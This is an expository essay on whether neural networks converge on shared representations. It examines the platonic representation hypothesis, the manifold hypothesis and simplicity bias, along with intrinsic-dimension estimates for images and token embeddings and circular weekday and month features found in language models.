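# Do learned models converge on shared structure? The manifold hypothesis, simplicity bias and the platonic representation hypothesis

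## What do the three hypotheses claim?

The platonic representation hypothesis is a conjecture about artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots and image recognisers. It holds that as these networks get better, they come to represent the world internally in much the same way, even when different people build them separately and train them on different data for different purposes. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) named the idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

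People often conflate the platonic representation hypothesis with two older ideas. The manifold hypothesis says that real data has far fewer degrees of freedom than the numbers used to record it, and simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to settle on simple solutions. The three claims are about different things, and each is better supported than the links used to combine them into one argument: the world has simple structure, networks favour simple structure, so they all learn the same structure.

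### Networks, representations and kernels

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and it passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. Each number in these lists is the activity of one "neuron". The last list is the output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog.

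Training is the search for good weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples, and an algorithm, nearly always some variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the loss. The loss usually depends only on the output, so it doesn't specify what the middle layers should contain.

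A network's representation of an input at a given layer is the list of numbers it computes for that input there. Two networks' lists can't be compared directly. One layer may have 768 neurons and the other 4,096, and even at equal width there is no reason to expect neuron 12 in one network to correspond to neuron 12 in the other. Comparison is even harder across modalities (kinds of input such as images, text or audio).

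The standard way around this is to compare relations between inputs. Multiplying the representations of two inputs entry by entry and adding up the results gives their inner product, a rough measure of how similarly the network represents them. The kernel is the table of inner products for every pair of inputs. A thousand inputs give a table with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, whatever the width of the network. A vision model that processes a thousand photographs and a language model that processes their captions therefore yield tables of the same size, and Huh and colleagues compare models in this way.

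A simple example shows what information the kernel preserves and what it discards. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so it represents each input as a point in the plane. The three inputs are photographs of a spaniel, a wolf and a lorry.

| | Original | Rotated by 90° | First coordinate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | (6, 1) |
| Wolf | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (4, 1) |
| Lorry | (−1, 3) | (−3, −1) | (−2, 3) |
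| Spaniel · wolf | 7 | 7 | 25 |
| Spaniel · lorry | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| Wolf · lorry | 1 | 1 | −5 |

The rotation preserves every inner product, although it changes every coordinate. It moves the spaniel to exactly where the lorry was, so anyone matching the two networks neuron by neuron would pair the wrong photographs. The doubling looks like a milder change, but it alters every inner product.

These three representations can all lead to the same output, because the next layer can undo the rotation by rotating its own weights backwards and undo the doubling by halving the weights on the first neuron. Some researchers have therefore wanted to ignore every change that a later layer could reverse. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that this ignores too much. Networks that start from different random weights develop similar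 directions of large variation, and gradient descent is sensitive to stretching, so a stretch like the doubling carries information about what the network learned. The paper would ignore only rotations and uniform changes of scale.

Rotations cannot always be ignored, because in some word representations each axis has a meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright", that a rotation destroys. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines equivalence only relative to a chosen group of transformations. A claim that two models have the same representation is incomplete unless it specifies which differences to ignore. A good part of the disagreement over convergence, including a 2026 dispute over the similarity scores themselves, comes from ignoring different ones.

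### Three claims about three different things

The manifold hypothesis is the claim that high-dimensional data tends to lie near a low-dimensional manifold. A manifold is a smooth curved surface, of any dimension, inside a larger space. The hypothesis is about data, so its truth doesn't depend on neural networks. *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data* (Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy, 2022) illustrates it with photographs of a car taken every five degrees around a circle. Each image has 384 × 288 pixels, so it is a point in a space of 110,592 dimensions. But only the camera angle varies, and when the images are plotted along their three main directions of variation, the points fall on a bent, irregular loop.

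"Near" and "smooth" need precise definitions, because a sufficiently contorted curve can pass close to any set of points, which would make the hypothesis true of all data. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) sets four limits. The manifold must have a given dimension, at most a given volume and at least a given "reach", and the mean squared distance from the data to the manifold must be small. Reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than this to the manifold has a single nearest point on it, so a curve that doubles back tightly on itself has a small reach. Under these limits the hypothesis can be false for some data, so it can be tested.

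Simplicity bias is the claim that, among all the functions that fit the training data, a neural network strongly favours those with short descriptions. Even in tiny problems, a huge number of functions can fit. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks that read seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. If the right answer is fixed for 64 of the 128 possible inputs, 2<sup>64</sup> functions, about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>, still fit. A learner that picks among these at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs, but the networks did far better when the target was simple.

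Some of this preference exists before training starts. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) drew a network's weights at random many millions of times and counted how often each function appeared. Simple functions appeared vastly more often than complex ones. Their upper bound on the probability of a function *f* is 2<sup>−*aK*(*f*) + *b*</sup>, where *K*(*f*) approximates the length of the function's shortest description and *a* and *b* are constants, so each additional bit of description lowers the bound by a constant factor. *K* measures only the complexity of the map from inputs to outputs, not that of the hidden layers.

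The platonic representation hypothesis claims that as networks grow larger and more competent, their learned representations become more alike across architectures, objectives and modalities by approaching "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks recover something of the reality behind them.

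The platonic representation hypothesis describes a trend, so one matching pair of models is weak evidence for it, and one needs to see agreement rise with ability. Under the hypothesis, models converge toward a statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues define this as a representation of the joint distribution over the events in the world that produce our data, which roughly means a representation of which events tend to happen together. They offer one concrete candidate, a kernel in which the similarity of two events is the logarithm of the ratio between how often they occur together and how often they would do so by chance.

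### Resembling each other and resembling the world

Models could be converging without heading for the endpoint that the platonic representation hypothesis proposes, and the weaker idea, that they converge at all, is older. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) described two extreme ways that training might go. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network has its own internals, incompatible with those of every other network, even one that differed only in its random starting weights. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks end up with roughly the same internals. The name comes from the opening line of Tolstoy's novel, which says that happy families are all alike.

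They drew two predictions from the second scenario. If two good networks have similar internals, connecting the early layers of one to the later layers of the other should not reduce performance much. If better networks have better versions of the same internals, replacing a weak network's early layers with those of a strong network should improve the weak one. Both predictions can be tested by model stitching, which joins the two parts with a small trained map that lines up their coordinates.

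Huh and colleagues describe their hypothesis as the Anna Karenina scenario plus the further claim that the representation shared by successful networks reflects a statistical model of the underlying world. This further claim needs its own evidence, because networks have other things in common that could make them converge. Their makers favour similar designs and work within similar hardware limits. Huh and colleagues list researchers' shared preferences, including the wish for systems that perform like humans, as a possible cause of convergence.

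Two papers question this part of the hypothesis on philosophical grounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) allows a modest reading, on which models converge on a shared statistical model of the structure that generates their observations. It finds the stronger reading not yet justified, and warns that some of the reported alignment may be spurious correlation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic interpretation on logical grounds. It argues that the counterpart of Plato's forms is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. This objection seems answerable, and is easier to answer than the worry about shared causes. A probability distribution is not a kernel, but one can compute a kernel from it, and models' kernels can approach that kernel.

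A comparison with something outside the models would help, and Huh and colleagues try one with colour. They build one representation of colours from which colours appear together in images, and another from how language models handle text. Both roughly match a standard map of how humans perceive colour differences. This is suggestive, although human colour vision is itself a representation of the world.

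### The combined argument

The case that Huh and colleagues make for convergence rests on the demands of many tasks, on model size and on simplicity bias. The manifold hypothesis is not on that list, but there is a reason to add it. As *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out, a representation is the joint product of a trained model and the data one feeds it, so facts about models alone are unlikely to explain why representations agree. With the data included, the full argument runs like this:

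1. Photographs, sentences and recordings come from one world in which comparatively few things vary, so the data lies near low-dimensional manifolds.
2. A network that does well on many tasks has to keep track of where on these manifolds an input lies.
3. Many functions would fit the training data, but simplicity bias steers separately trained networks towards the same one.
4. Networks that compute the same function have the same representation, up to a rotation or some other harmless change.
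5. What they share reflects the world, and not some other thing they have in common.

The questions that follow test these steps. The three hypotheses, which concern data, learners and outcomes respectively, could each be plausible even if the first two do not imply the third.

Networks can represent the same low-dimensional data in different ways. The car photographs vary with a single angle, which a network could encode as one number from 0 to 355. That puts the first and last photographs at opposite ends of the scale, though they look almost identical. A network could instead encode the angle as a point on a circle, which makes them neighbours, or on a lopsided loop that gives most of the room to the front of the car. The angle can be recovered exactly from all three encodings, but their kernels differ. In the theory of Whiteley and colleagues, the manifold in the data likewise matches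 the hidden variable's topology (a loop for a loop) under mild conditions, but matches its distances only under further assumptions. Different kinds of data about the same world may also have different manifolds, since a sentence can state a belief in free speech, which is hard to convey in a photograph.

Step 3 requires more than simplicity bias. When Mingard and colleagues trained the same network from 1,000 random starting points on the same 64 examples, it learned many different functions, most often simple ones. The bias therefore makes some functions more likely but does not determine which one a network learns. Huh and colleagues also claim that the bias grows stronger as models get bigger. The random-weights argument does not support this claim, because Valle Pérez and colleagues expected the probability of a given function to depend little on the number of parameters, once the network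 is large enough to express it.

The widest gap is at step 4. A network with one hidden neuron can multiply its input by 6 using weights of 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or 60 and 0.1. The function is identical and equally simple in all three cases, but the hidden value for an input of 1 is 2, 1 or 60. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves the general version for networks with two layers and no nonlinearity between them. Inserting any invertible matrix after the first layer and its inverse before the second changes the hidden representation but not the output. With enough neurons, the hidden representation can take almost any form. The paper shows a network that has perfectly learned where some items sit in a hierarchy, but whose hidden layer arranges those items in the shape of an elephant.

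In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied, minimising the sum of the squared weights fixes the hidden representation up to rotations and reflections, and so fixes the kernel completely. Among the ways of multiplying by 6 with two weights, that sum is 13 for 2 and 3, 37 for 1 and 6, and smallest, at 12, when both weights are √6 (or both −√6). Braun and colleagues also found that choosing a simpler function, by giving the overall input-output map the smallest possible norm (a measure of its size), does not constrain the hidden layer any further. Good performance on new data does not fix the representation either.

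At least one example outside linear networks shows that two networks can produce the same output with very different internals. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one found by an open-ended evolutionary search and the other trained with SGD. Their individual neurons look nothing alike. The evolved network comes close to handling each regularity of the image once, while the SGD network splits it into redundant and entangled pieces. The comparison covers only one picture, and the two networks came from very different procedures, so it is weak evidence about whether two SGD-trained networks would differ as much.

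Huh and colleagues grant that two models can agree on all the training data and differ inside, and they appeal to simplicity bias to rule out such differences. A bias towards simple functions cannot do this, because it affects which function a network computes, not how the network computes it. But they also mention weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises large weights, which is much closer to the kind of economy that determines internal structure in the linear case. Step 4 therefore needs an additional premise about how networks compute a function, and whether large nonlinear networks satisfy that premise is an open question.

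## Does real data lie near low-dimensional manifolds?

The combined argument starts from the claim that photographs, sentences and recordings vary in comparatively few ways. For images, the evidence is fairly good if "few" means far fewer than the number of pixels and the argument doesn't depend on a specific number. It is hard to say what the claim means for text.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats two observations from an older textbook that make the claim plausible for images. First, slightly changing the brightness or contrast of a photograph gives another plausible photograph, so smooth changes can lead from one image to others nearby. Second, random pixels practically never form a picture, so real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible ones. But a set can fill a tiny part of a space without being low-dimensional.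 If one halves every side of a cube in 150,528 dimensions, the new cube has 1/2<sup>150,528</sup> of the old volume and still has 150,528 dimensions. The second observation therefore doesn't show that images are low-dimensional, and their dimension has to be measured.

### Measuring dimension from neighbours

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which data varies locally, and one can detect it by counting neighbours. Doubling the radius of a small ball around a point on a curve doubles the length of curve inside the ball. On a surface it quadruples the area inside, and on a *d*-dimensional manifold it multiplies the volume inside by 2<sup>*d*</sup>. The formal version, the pointwise dimension, is the limit of log *μ*(*r*) / log *r* as *r* shrinks to zero, where *μ*(*r*) is the probability that a data point falls within distance *r* of the chosen point.

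We can't take that limit with a finite dataset, because a small enough ball contains no other points, so estimators use the nearest points available. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) presents the simplest estimator, which uses only the distances *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> from each point to its first and second nearest neighbours.

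Suppose the data has constant density around a point, out as far as the second neighbour. The first neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the *d*-dimensional ball of radius *r*<sub>2</sub>. The chance that it lies within *r*<sub>2</sub>/*t* of the centre is the ratio of the two balls' volumes, *t*<sup>−*d*</sup>. So the ratio *r*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sub>1</sub> exceeds *t* with probability *t*<sup>−*d*</sup>, whatever the density. The logarithm of the ratio then has an average of 1/*d*, and for *N* points this gives the estimate

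*d* = *N* / Σ log(*r*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sub>1</sub>).

If the mean logarithm is 0.05, the dimension is 20, and the second neighbour is typically about 5% further away than the first. In two dimensions the mean logarithm would be 0.5 and the gap about 65%. In 200 dimensions the gap would be 0.5%, so at high dimension the estimate depends on very small differences between distances.

Facco and colleagues fit a straight line to the distribution of the ratios instead of using this formula. They first discard the largest tenth of the ratios because a few outliers can ruin the result. On 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with very heavy tails, they estimated a dimension of 6.05 with all the points and 22.16 after trimming. Pope and colleagues use a maximum likelihood estimator that averages over each point's *k* nearest neighbours, which reduces to the formula above when *k* is 2.

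Both methods assume roughly constant density within each neighbourhood and independent samples from something smooth. Sharp boundaries violate the first assumption. Noise makes the estimate depend on the scale at which the data is examined. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With samples of about 1,000 points, the estimate was 2. With more points, neighbours were closer together, so noise made up more of the distance between them and the estimate rose. They recommend repeating the estimate at many sample sizes and looking for a plateau. For handwritten 2s, the plateau was at 300 to 500 images, where the estimated dimension was 13.4.

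Cameras produce this kind of noise. *3L-D* (2026), a dataset of scenes photographed at six light levels, reports that the clean images have low intrinsic dimension and that noise adds random directions at the fine scale where nearest-neighbour methods operate.

Different estimators can give very different dimensions for the same data. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight of them on 698 pictures of a sculpted face. The pictures vary in only three ways (two camera angles and the lighting), so the right answer should be 3. Six estimators gave between 3.4 and 5.9, but the other two gave 10 and 26. For handwritten 1s, where researchers expect 8 to 11, the results ranged from 7.9 to 84.7.

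The two-neighbour and maximum likelihood methods also underestimate high dimensions, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that the error grows drastically as the true dimension rises. The estimates can also mislead when used for comparisons, although they are usually defended as lower bounds that are still useful for that purpose. Almost every kind of network layer can stretch distances by at most some fixed factor, and a map with that property cannot increase dimension. So the true dimension can only fall or stay level as data passes through these layers, yet the estimates rise through the early layers of both vision and language models. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the estimates there track how evenly the representations' variance is spread across directions, rather than their dimension. Their result concerns hidden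 layers, but the same estimators are used on raw images.

### What a proper test would decide

An estimator returns a number for any cloud of points, whether or not the points lie near a manifold. The test by Fefferman and colleagues is meant to check whether they do. The least familiar of its four limits is on reach, the distance from the manifold to the closest place that has more than one nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because the closest such place is its centre. A hairpin whose arms run 0.2 apart has reach of at most 0.1, however gently it curves elsewhere. Requiring a minimum reach therefore rules out both sharp bends and places where the manifold nearly touches itself.

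Given a dimension *d*, a volume *V*, a reach *τ* and an error *ε*, the test picks one of two statements:

1. Some *d*-dimensional manifold with volume at most *CV* and reach at least *τ*/*C* has a mean squared distance of at most *Cε* from the data.
2. No *d*-dimensional manifold with volume at most *V*/*C* and reach at least *Cτ* has a mean squared distance of at most *ε*/*C* from the data.

The constant *C* depends only on *d*. At least one statement must be true, since any manifold that refutes the second also satisfies the looser limits of the first. In borderline cases both are true, and either answer counts as correct.

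If the data fits in a ball of radius 1, the number of samples needed is of the order of

(*M* ln<sup>4</sup>(*M*/*ε*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*<sup>2</sup>, where *M* = *V*(1/*τ*<sup>*d*</sup> + 1/(*ετ*)<sup>*d*/2</sup>)

and *δ* is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer. The number of pixels appears nowhere. If a thumbnail and a poster-sized photograph had the same *d*, *V* and *τ*, they would need the same number of samples. But the intrinsic dimension appears as an exponent. With a reach of 0.1, the term 1/*τ*<sup>*d*</sup> is 100 for a surface and 10<sup>20</sup> for a 20-dimensional manifold.

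This theorem shows that a test is possible, but the test isn't practical. The number of arithmetic steps grows exponentially with the sample size, and Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, complain that the values of key constants are missing, so nobody can run the test as published. The well-known image studies measured dimension instead of using this test.

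### The evidence from images

Fefferman and colleagues cite a study of 3 × 3 pixel image patches, each a point in nine dimensions, which found that the patches lie approximately on a Klein bottle. This is a closed two-dimensional surface, like a torus joined up with a twist, that has no inside or outside. Two dimensions seem reasonable, since patches this small have room for little more than an edge or a stripe at some angle and position. The study identified the shape of the data as well as its dimension, but a reduction from nine dimensions to two is little evidence about whole photographs.

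Pope and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of image datasets, using between 3 and 20 neighbours per point. Their estimates were 7 to 13 for handwritten digits (MNIST), 13 to 26 for small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 pixel values each.

They checked the method on pictures whose dimension they could limit. The image generator BigGAN turns 128 input numbers into a picture. If all but ten of these numbers stay at zero, the pictures cannot have more than ten dimensions. For pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, the estimates settled near 10. They then changed how many of the numbers could vary, using 10,000 pictures each time.

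| Numbers left free | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from 5 neighbours | 1.7 | 4.1 | 9.3 | 15.7 | 23.5 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| Estimate from 20 neighbours | 2.2 | 5.5 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 31.3 |

The estimates are good up to 16 and then level off, with no difference between 64 and 128. The generator may make little use of the extra dimensions, but another experiment by Pope and colleagues suggests that the estimator is at fault. They added random noise to CIFAR-10 in 256 independent directions, so the dimension had to be at least 256, but the estimates were 20 to 28. With 2,560 noise directions, the estimates were 136 to 197. They expected some underestimate because they had few samples and the noise was small compared with the differences between images. The estimator could miss fine variation in natural photographs for the same reasons.

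So 43 is not a reliable count of the ways in which ImageNet's photographs vary, and the true figure could be in the hundreds. But even if the estimate were too low by a factor of 20, about the worst error in the noise experiment, the dimension would be 860, still less than 1% of the number of pixel values.

A single estimate of dimension for a whole dataset also hides variation within it. It takes fewer numbers to describe a handwritten 1 than an 8, and there may be no smooth path from a 2 to an 8 on which every intermediate image is a digit. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes that images lie on several disconnected manifolds of different dimensions. Only the difference in dimensions is new, because the usual definition already counts several separate manifolds of equal dimension as one manifold.

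Brown and colleagues tested for disconnection by comparing one generator per class with a single generator for all classes, using the same amount of compute. A continuous generator fed with ordinary random noise cannot produce a disconnected set of images, because it must also produce images in between, so separate generators should do better if the classes really are disconnected. The score was a standard distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. Separate generators improved it from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Splitting the images at random instead of by class made both scores worse, so the extra parameters do not explain the gain. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the differences were within the noise. On CIFAR-100, separate generators did much worse (209.9 against 145.0), which Brown and colleagues attribute to having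 too few images per class.

This shows that classes are easier to model separately, which is a bit weaker than showing they are disconnected. Two classes joined by a thin bridge of rare images would probably give the same result. The evidence that classes have different dimensions is more direct, since the estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset tested except SVHN. On CIFAR-100, classes with higher estimates were somewhat harder to classify, with correlations around −0.25. But matching each generator's number of inputs to the estimated dimension of its class or cluster did not improve the generated images, except on artificial data with a large gap between the dimensions.

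The union version changes the combined argument but does not refute it. A network can no longer track an input with one set of coordinates. It has to identify which manifold the input is on, and the useful coordinates may differ between manifolds.

### Why low dimension would help learning

A model that learns from examples has to fill in the gaps between them, and in many dimensions the gaps are large. Sampling just the corners of a *d*-dimensional cube takes 2<sup>*d*</sup> examples. If networks can exploit the structure of the data, the relevant *d* is the intrinsic dimension, which would help explain how they learn from a few thousand photographs.

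Pope and colleagues tested this by training a network to tell generated images of basenjis from generated images of beagles. When they raised the number of free inputs to the generator from 16 to 128 and kept the image size fixed, the network needed more examples to reach the same accuracy. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side, with the free inputs kept at 128, made little or no difference. Real datasets with higher estimated intrinsic dimension also mostly needed more examples, with some exceptions when training sets were small. However, they enlarged the generated images by repeating pixels, which adds coordinates but no detail.

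Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, used the idea to predict how quickly a network's loss falls as it gains parameters. When training data is plentiful, the loss falls roughly as *P*<sup>−*α*</sup>, where *P* is the number of parameters. They predicted that *α* is about 4/*d*, where *d* is the manifold's dimension. The 4 arises if the network divides the manifold into about *P* cells and fits a linear function in each. It takes about *s*<sup>−*d*</sup> cells of width *s* to cover the manifold, so *s* shrinks as *P*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>. A linear fit to a smooth function is off by about *s*<sup>2</sup>, so the squared error is about *s*<sup>4</sup>, or *P*<sup>−4/*d*</sup>.

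At *d* = 20, this gives *α* = 0.2, and halving the loss takes 32 times as many parameters. At *d* = 40, it takes 1,024 times as many. If *d* were the number of pixel values in an ImageNet picture, it would take 2<sup>37,632</sup> times as many, which would make deep learning on photographs infeasible.

The prediction has done well when researchers control the data. Sharma and Kaplan trained one network to imitate another with random weights, which let them vary *d* and measure the exponent separately, and the results agreed with the theory. They also tested the prediction on image classifiers and GPT-type language models. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) traces the exponents for both model size and data size to the intrinsic dimension. It also found that merging the classes into broader ones left the data exponent unchanged, which suggests that the exponent comes from the images rather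 than the task. The same paper links the exponents in linear models to how quickly the variation along the kernel's successive directions shrinks, so dimension may not be the only way to describe what determines the exponents.

On natural data, the prediction is only as precise as the estimate of *d*. Pope and colleagues got 7, 11, 21 and 96 for CIFAR-10 from four estimators, although they distrusted all but the one that gave 21. With these values, the predicted exponent, 4/*d*, ranges from 0.04 to 0.57. A theory compatible with that range is hard to refute, so agreement with it on real photographs is only weak support.

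### The case against, from language models

The most direct challenge to the hypothesis comes from text. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a learned vector for each one. Robinson and colleagues asked whether these vectors lie on a manifold.

Their test counts how many other tokens lie within a given distance of a chosen token. On a *d*-dimensional manifold, the count grows as the distance to the power *d*, so a log-log plot of count against distance is a straight line with slope *d*. If the slope changes significantly at a distance smaller than the reach, the test rejects the manifold hypothesis at that token. A second version allows the slope to fall with distance and rejects only when it rises, because a narrow ribbon has two dimensions up close but looks like a line from further away.

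The tests covered four open models at a significance level of 0.001. Even if every token satisfied the manifold hypothesis, uncorrected tests at this level would reject it for about one token in a thousand.

| Model | Tokens | Rejections | Expected by chance if uncorrected | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 5 × 10<sup>−9</sup> |
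| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |

Robinson and colleagues report about as many rejections as chance alone would produce, though they call them frequent. They say their p-values account for multiple testing but don't explain how. Most of the rejections could be flukes unless the correction covers all the tokens. The rejections with the smallest p-values look genuine either way, because those p-values are still about 0.01 or less after being multiplied by the number of tokens, the usual crude correction. The less strict version of the test rejected 19 tokens in GPT2, three in Mistral7B, one in Llemma7B and none in Pythia6.9B.

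Their second argument doesn't depend on counting rejections. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but near GPT2's tokens, at short distances, a quarter of the estimates were 20 or below and a quarter were 531 or above. Estimators cope poorly with high dimensions, so one shouldn't take these numbers literally, but it would be surprising if the whole spread were error. A union of manifolds of different dimensions could explain the spread. Llemma7B's vectors seem to fill all 4,096 available dimensions at short distances, but the median estimate at longer distances is 11, so whether they count as low-dimensional depends on the scale.

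The test has two further limits. Robinson and colleagues judged the reach by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens, and they acknowledge that a sharply curved manifold could still fit if the true reach is smaller. They also tested the vectors that a model assigns to tokens, which are a product of training and not the data itself.

### Refuting an approximate claim

Images do not lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, because sensor noise pushes every photograph off it in thousands of directions. The claim that they lie near one can be refuted only if it comes with limits such as those Fefferman and colleagues set on the manifold's volume and reach. Pope and colleagues and Brown and colleagues show that images have few local degrees of freedom, but they set no limits on volume or reach, so they do not show that a reasonably smooth surface fits the images.

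Robinson and colleagues' result may also be compatible with the approximate claim. Fefferman and colleagues measure fit by an average over the data, which failures at 68 of 50,257 tokens would barely change. The rejections matter more to someone who needs smoothness at every token, for instance to guarantee that similar prompts get similar answers.

Text poses a more basic difficulty because, as Schulte and Rügamer point out, a vocabulary is finite, and a finite set of points has an intrinsic dimension of exactly zero. The same is true of the hidden representations of finite token sequences. Schulte and Rügamer limit this result to token-based models. Stored pixels also take only finitely many values, but adjacent values represent almost the same brightness, so we lose little by treating them as samples from a continuum. Adjacent vocabulary entries, however, may be unrelated, and there is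 no sentence halfway between "the dog barked" and "the dog slept".

A claim that text has, say, 20 dimensions could then be about the situations and meanings behind the sentences, or about the vectors that models compute, but not about the strings of tokens. The situations and meanings may well vary continuously, but nobody can sample them directly. Structure in the vectors may come from the training rather than from the world. Llemma7B and Mistral7B have identical vocabularies, but Robinson and colleagues found irregularities at different tokens in each. They take this as a sign that training shapes the geometry, although the two lists of tokens would also differ if most of the rejections were flukes.

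## What curved structure appears inside trained networks?

The geometry of a network's hidden layers can differ from that of its data. These layers contain low-dimensional curved shapes, and the clearest ones represent single concepts, such as the days of the week. Researchers have also measured the intrinsic dimension of whole layers, but those results are harder to interpret.

### Dimension from layer to layer

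This work began with image networks. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini and colleagues, 2019) is among the studies that Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley cite, in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025), as finding representations on low-dimensional manifolds that bend through many more dimensions. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) measured two image classifiers, one for pictures of clothing and one for CIFAR-10. In both, the early layers raised the estimated dimension and the final layers lowered it. A common interpretation is that early layers generate many features of the picture and late layers select the ones that matter for its label.

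Later studies found something similar in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) studied transformers that model protein sequences and others that reconstruct images. Semantic information was clearest at the end of the first peak in dimension, so the paper recommends using the layer where the dimension reaches a local minimum. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) examined five language models on three datasets and found a central phase of high dimension. During this peak, rather than just after it, the representations first captured a full linguistic abstraction of the input, first became useful for other tasks, and predicted the representations of other language models. Models that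 reached this phase earlier were better at predicting text.

Schulte and Rügamer showed that such peaks can't be real increases in dimension. In the two image classifiers, the estimated dimension rose by a factor of about 1.16 even across ReLU, a nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero and can't raise the true dimension.

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) offers a possible explanation. If a flat sheet is stretched enormously in one direction, a finite sample from it looks like a line, so a dimension estimator returns 1. A layer that undid the stretch would raise the estimate without adding a dimension. On the paper's own synthetic data, the estimates fell steadily with depth. The profile also depends on the architecture. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that the ordered groups of images form abruptly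 near the output in convolutional networks but gradually in a vision transformer.

The rise and fall therefore helps researchers choose which layers to read from, but it gives little information about the shape of what those layers contain. To study that shape, researchers have looked at one concept at a time.

### Days and months in a circle

Much work on the internals of language models assumes that a model encodes each feature, or property of the input, as a single direction in its representation. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need at least two dimensions and don't split into simpler ones. Latitude and longitude would count as two features if they varied independently. A circle doesn't split, because one coordinate of a point limits the other to two values.

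Engels and colleagues searched for curved structure with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's representations as combinations of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Two vectors are enough to describe a circle, but most points on it would need both, and the training penalises using more vectors than necessary. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn many similar vectors that point to different parts of the circle. The researchers grouped similar vectors, rebuilt the representations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, they found weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. Weekdays and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. The GPT-2 circles were exceptional among 1,000 groups, and the researchers don't know why they found so few other interpretable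 groups.

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. The researchers then fitted a plane in which the days form a circle, moved the representation of "Monday" to another day's position on the circle, and replaced the part of the representation outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole representation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, the answer depended on the angle.

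This is good evidence that the models read the day or month from the circle, but not that they add by rotating around it. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems, about as many as it would by guessing. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that although Llama-3.1-8B's months form a circle, it adds with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for other sums, not around a twelve-month cycle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

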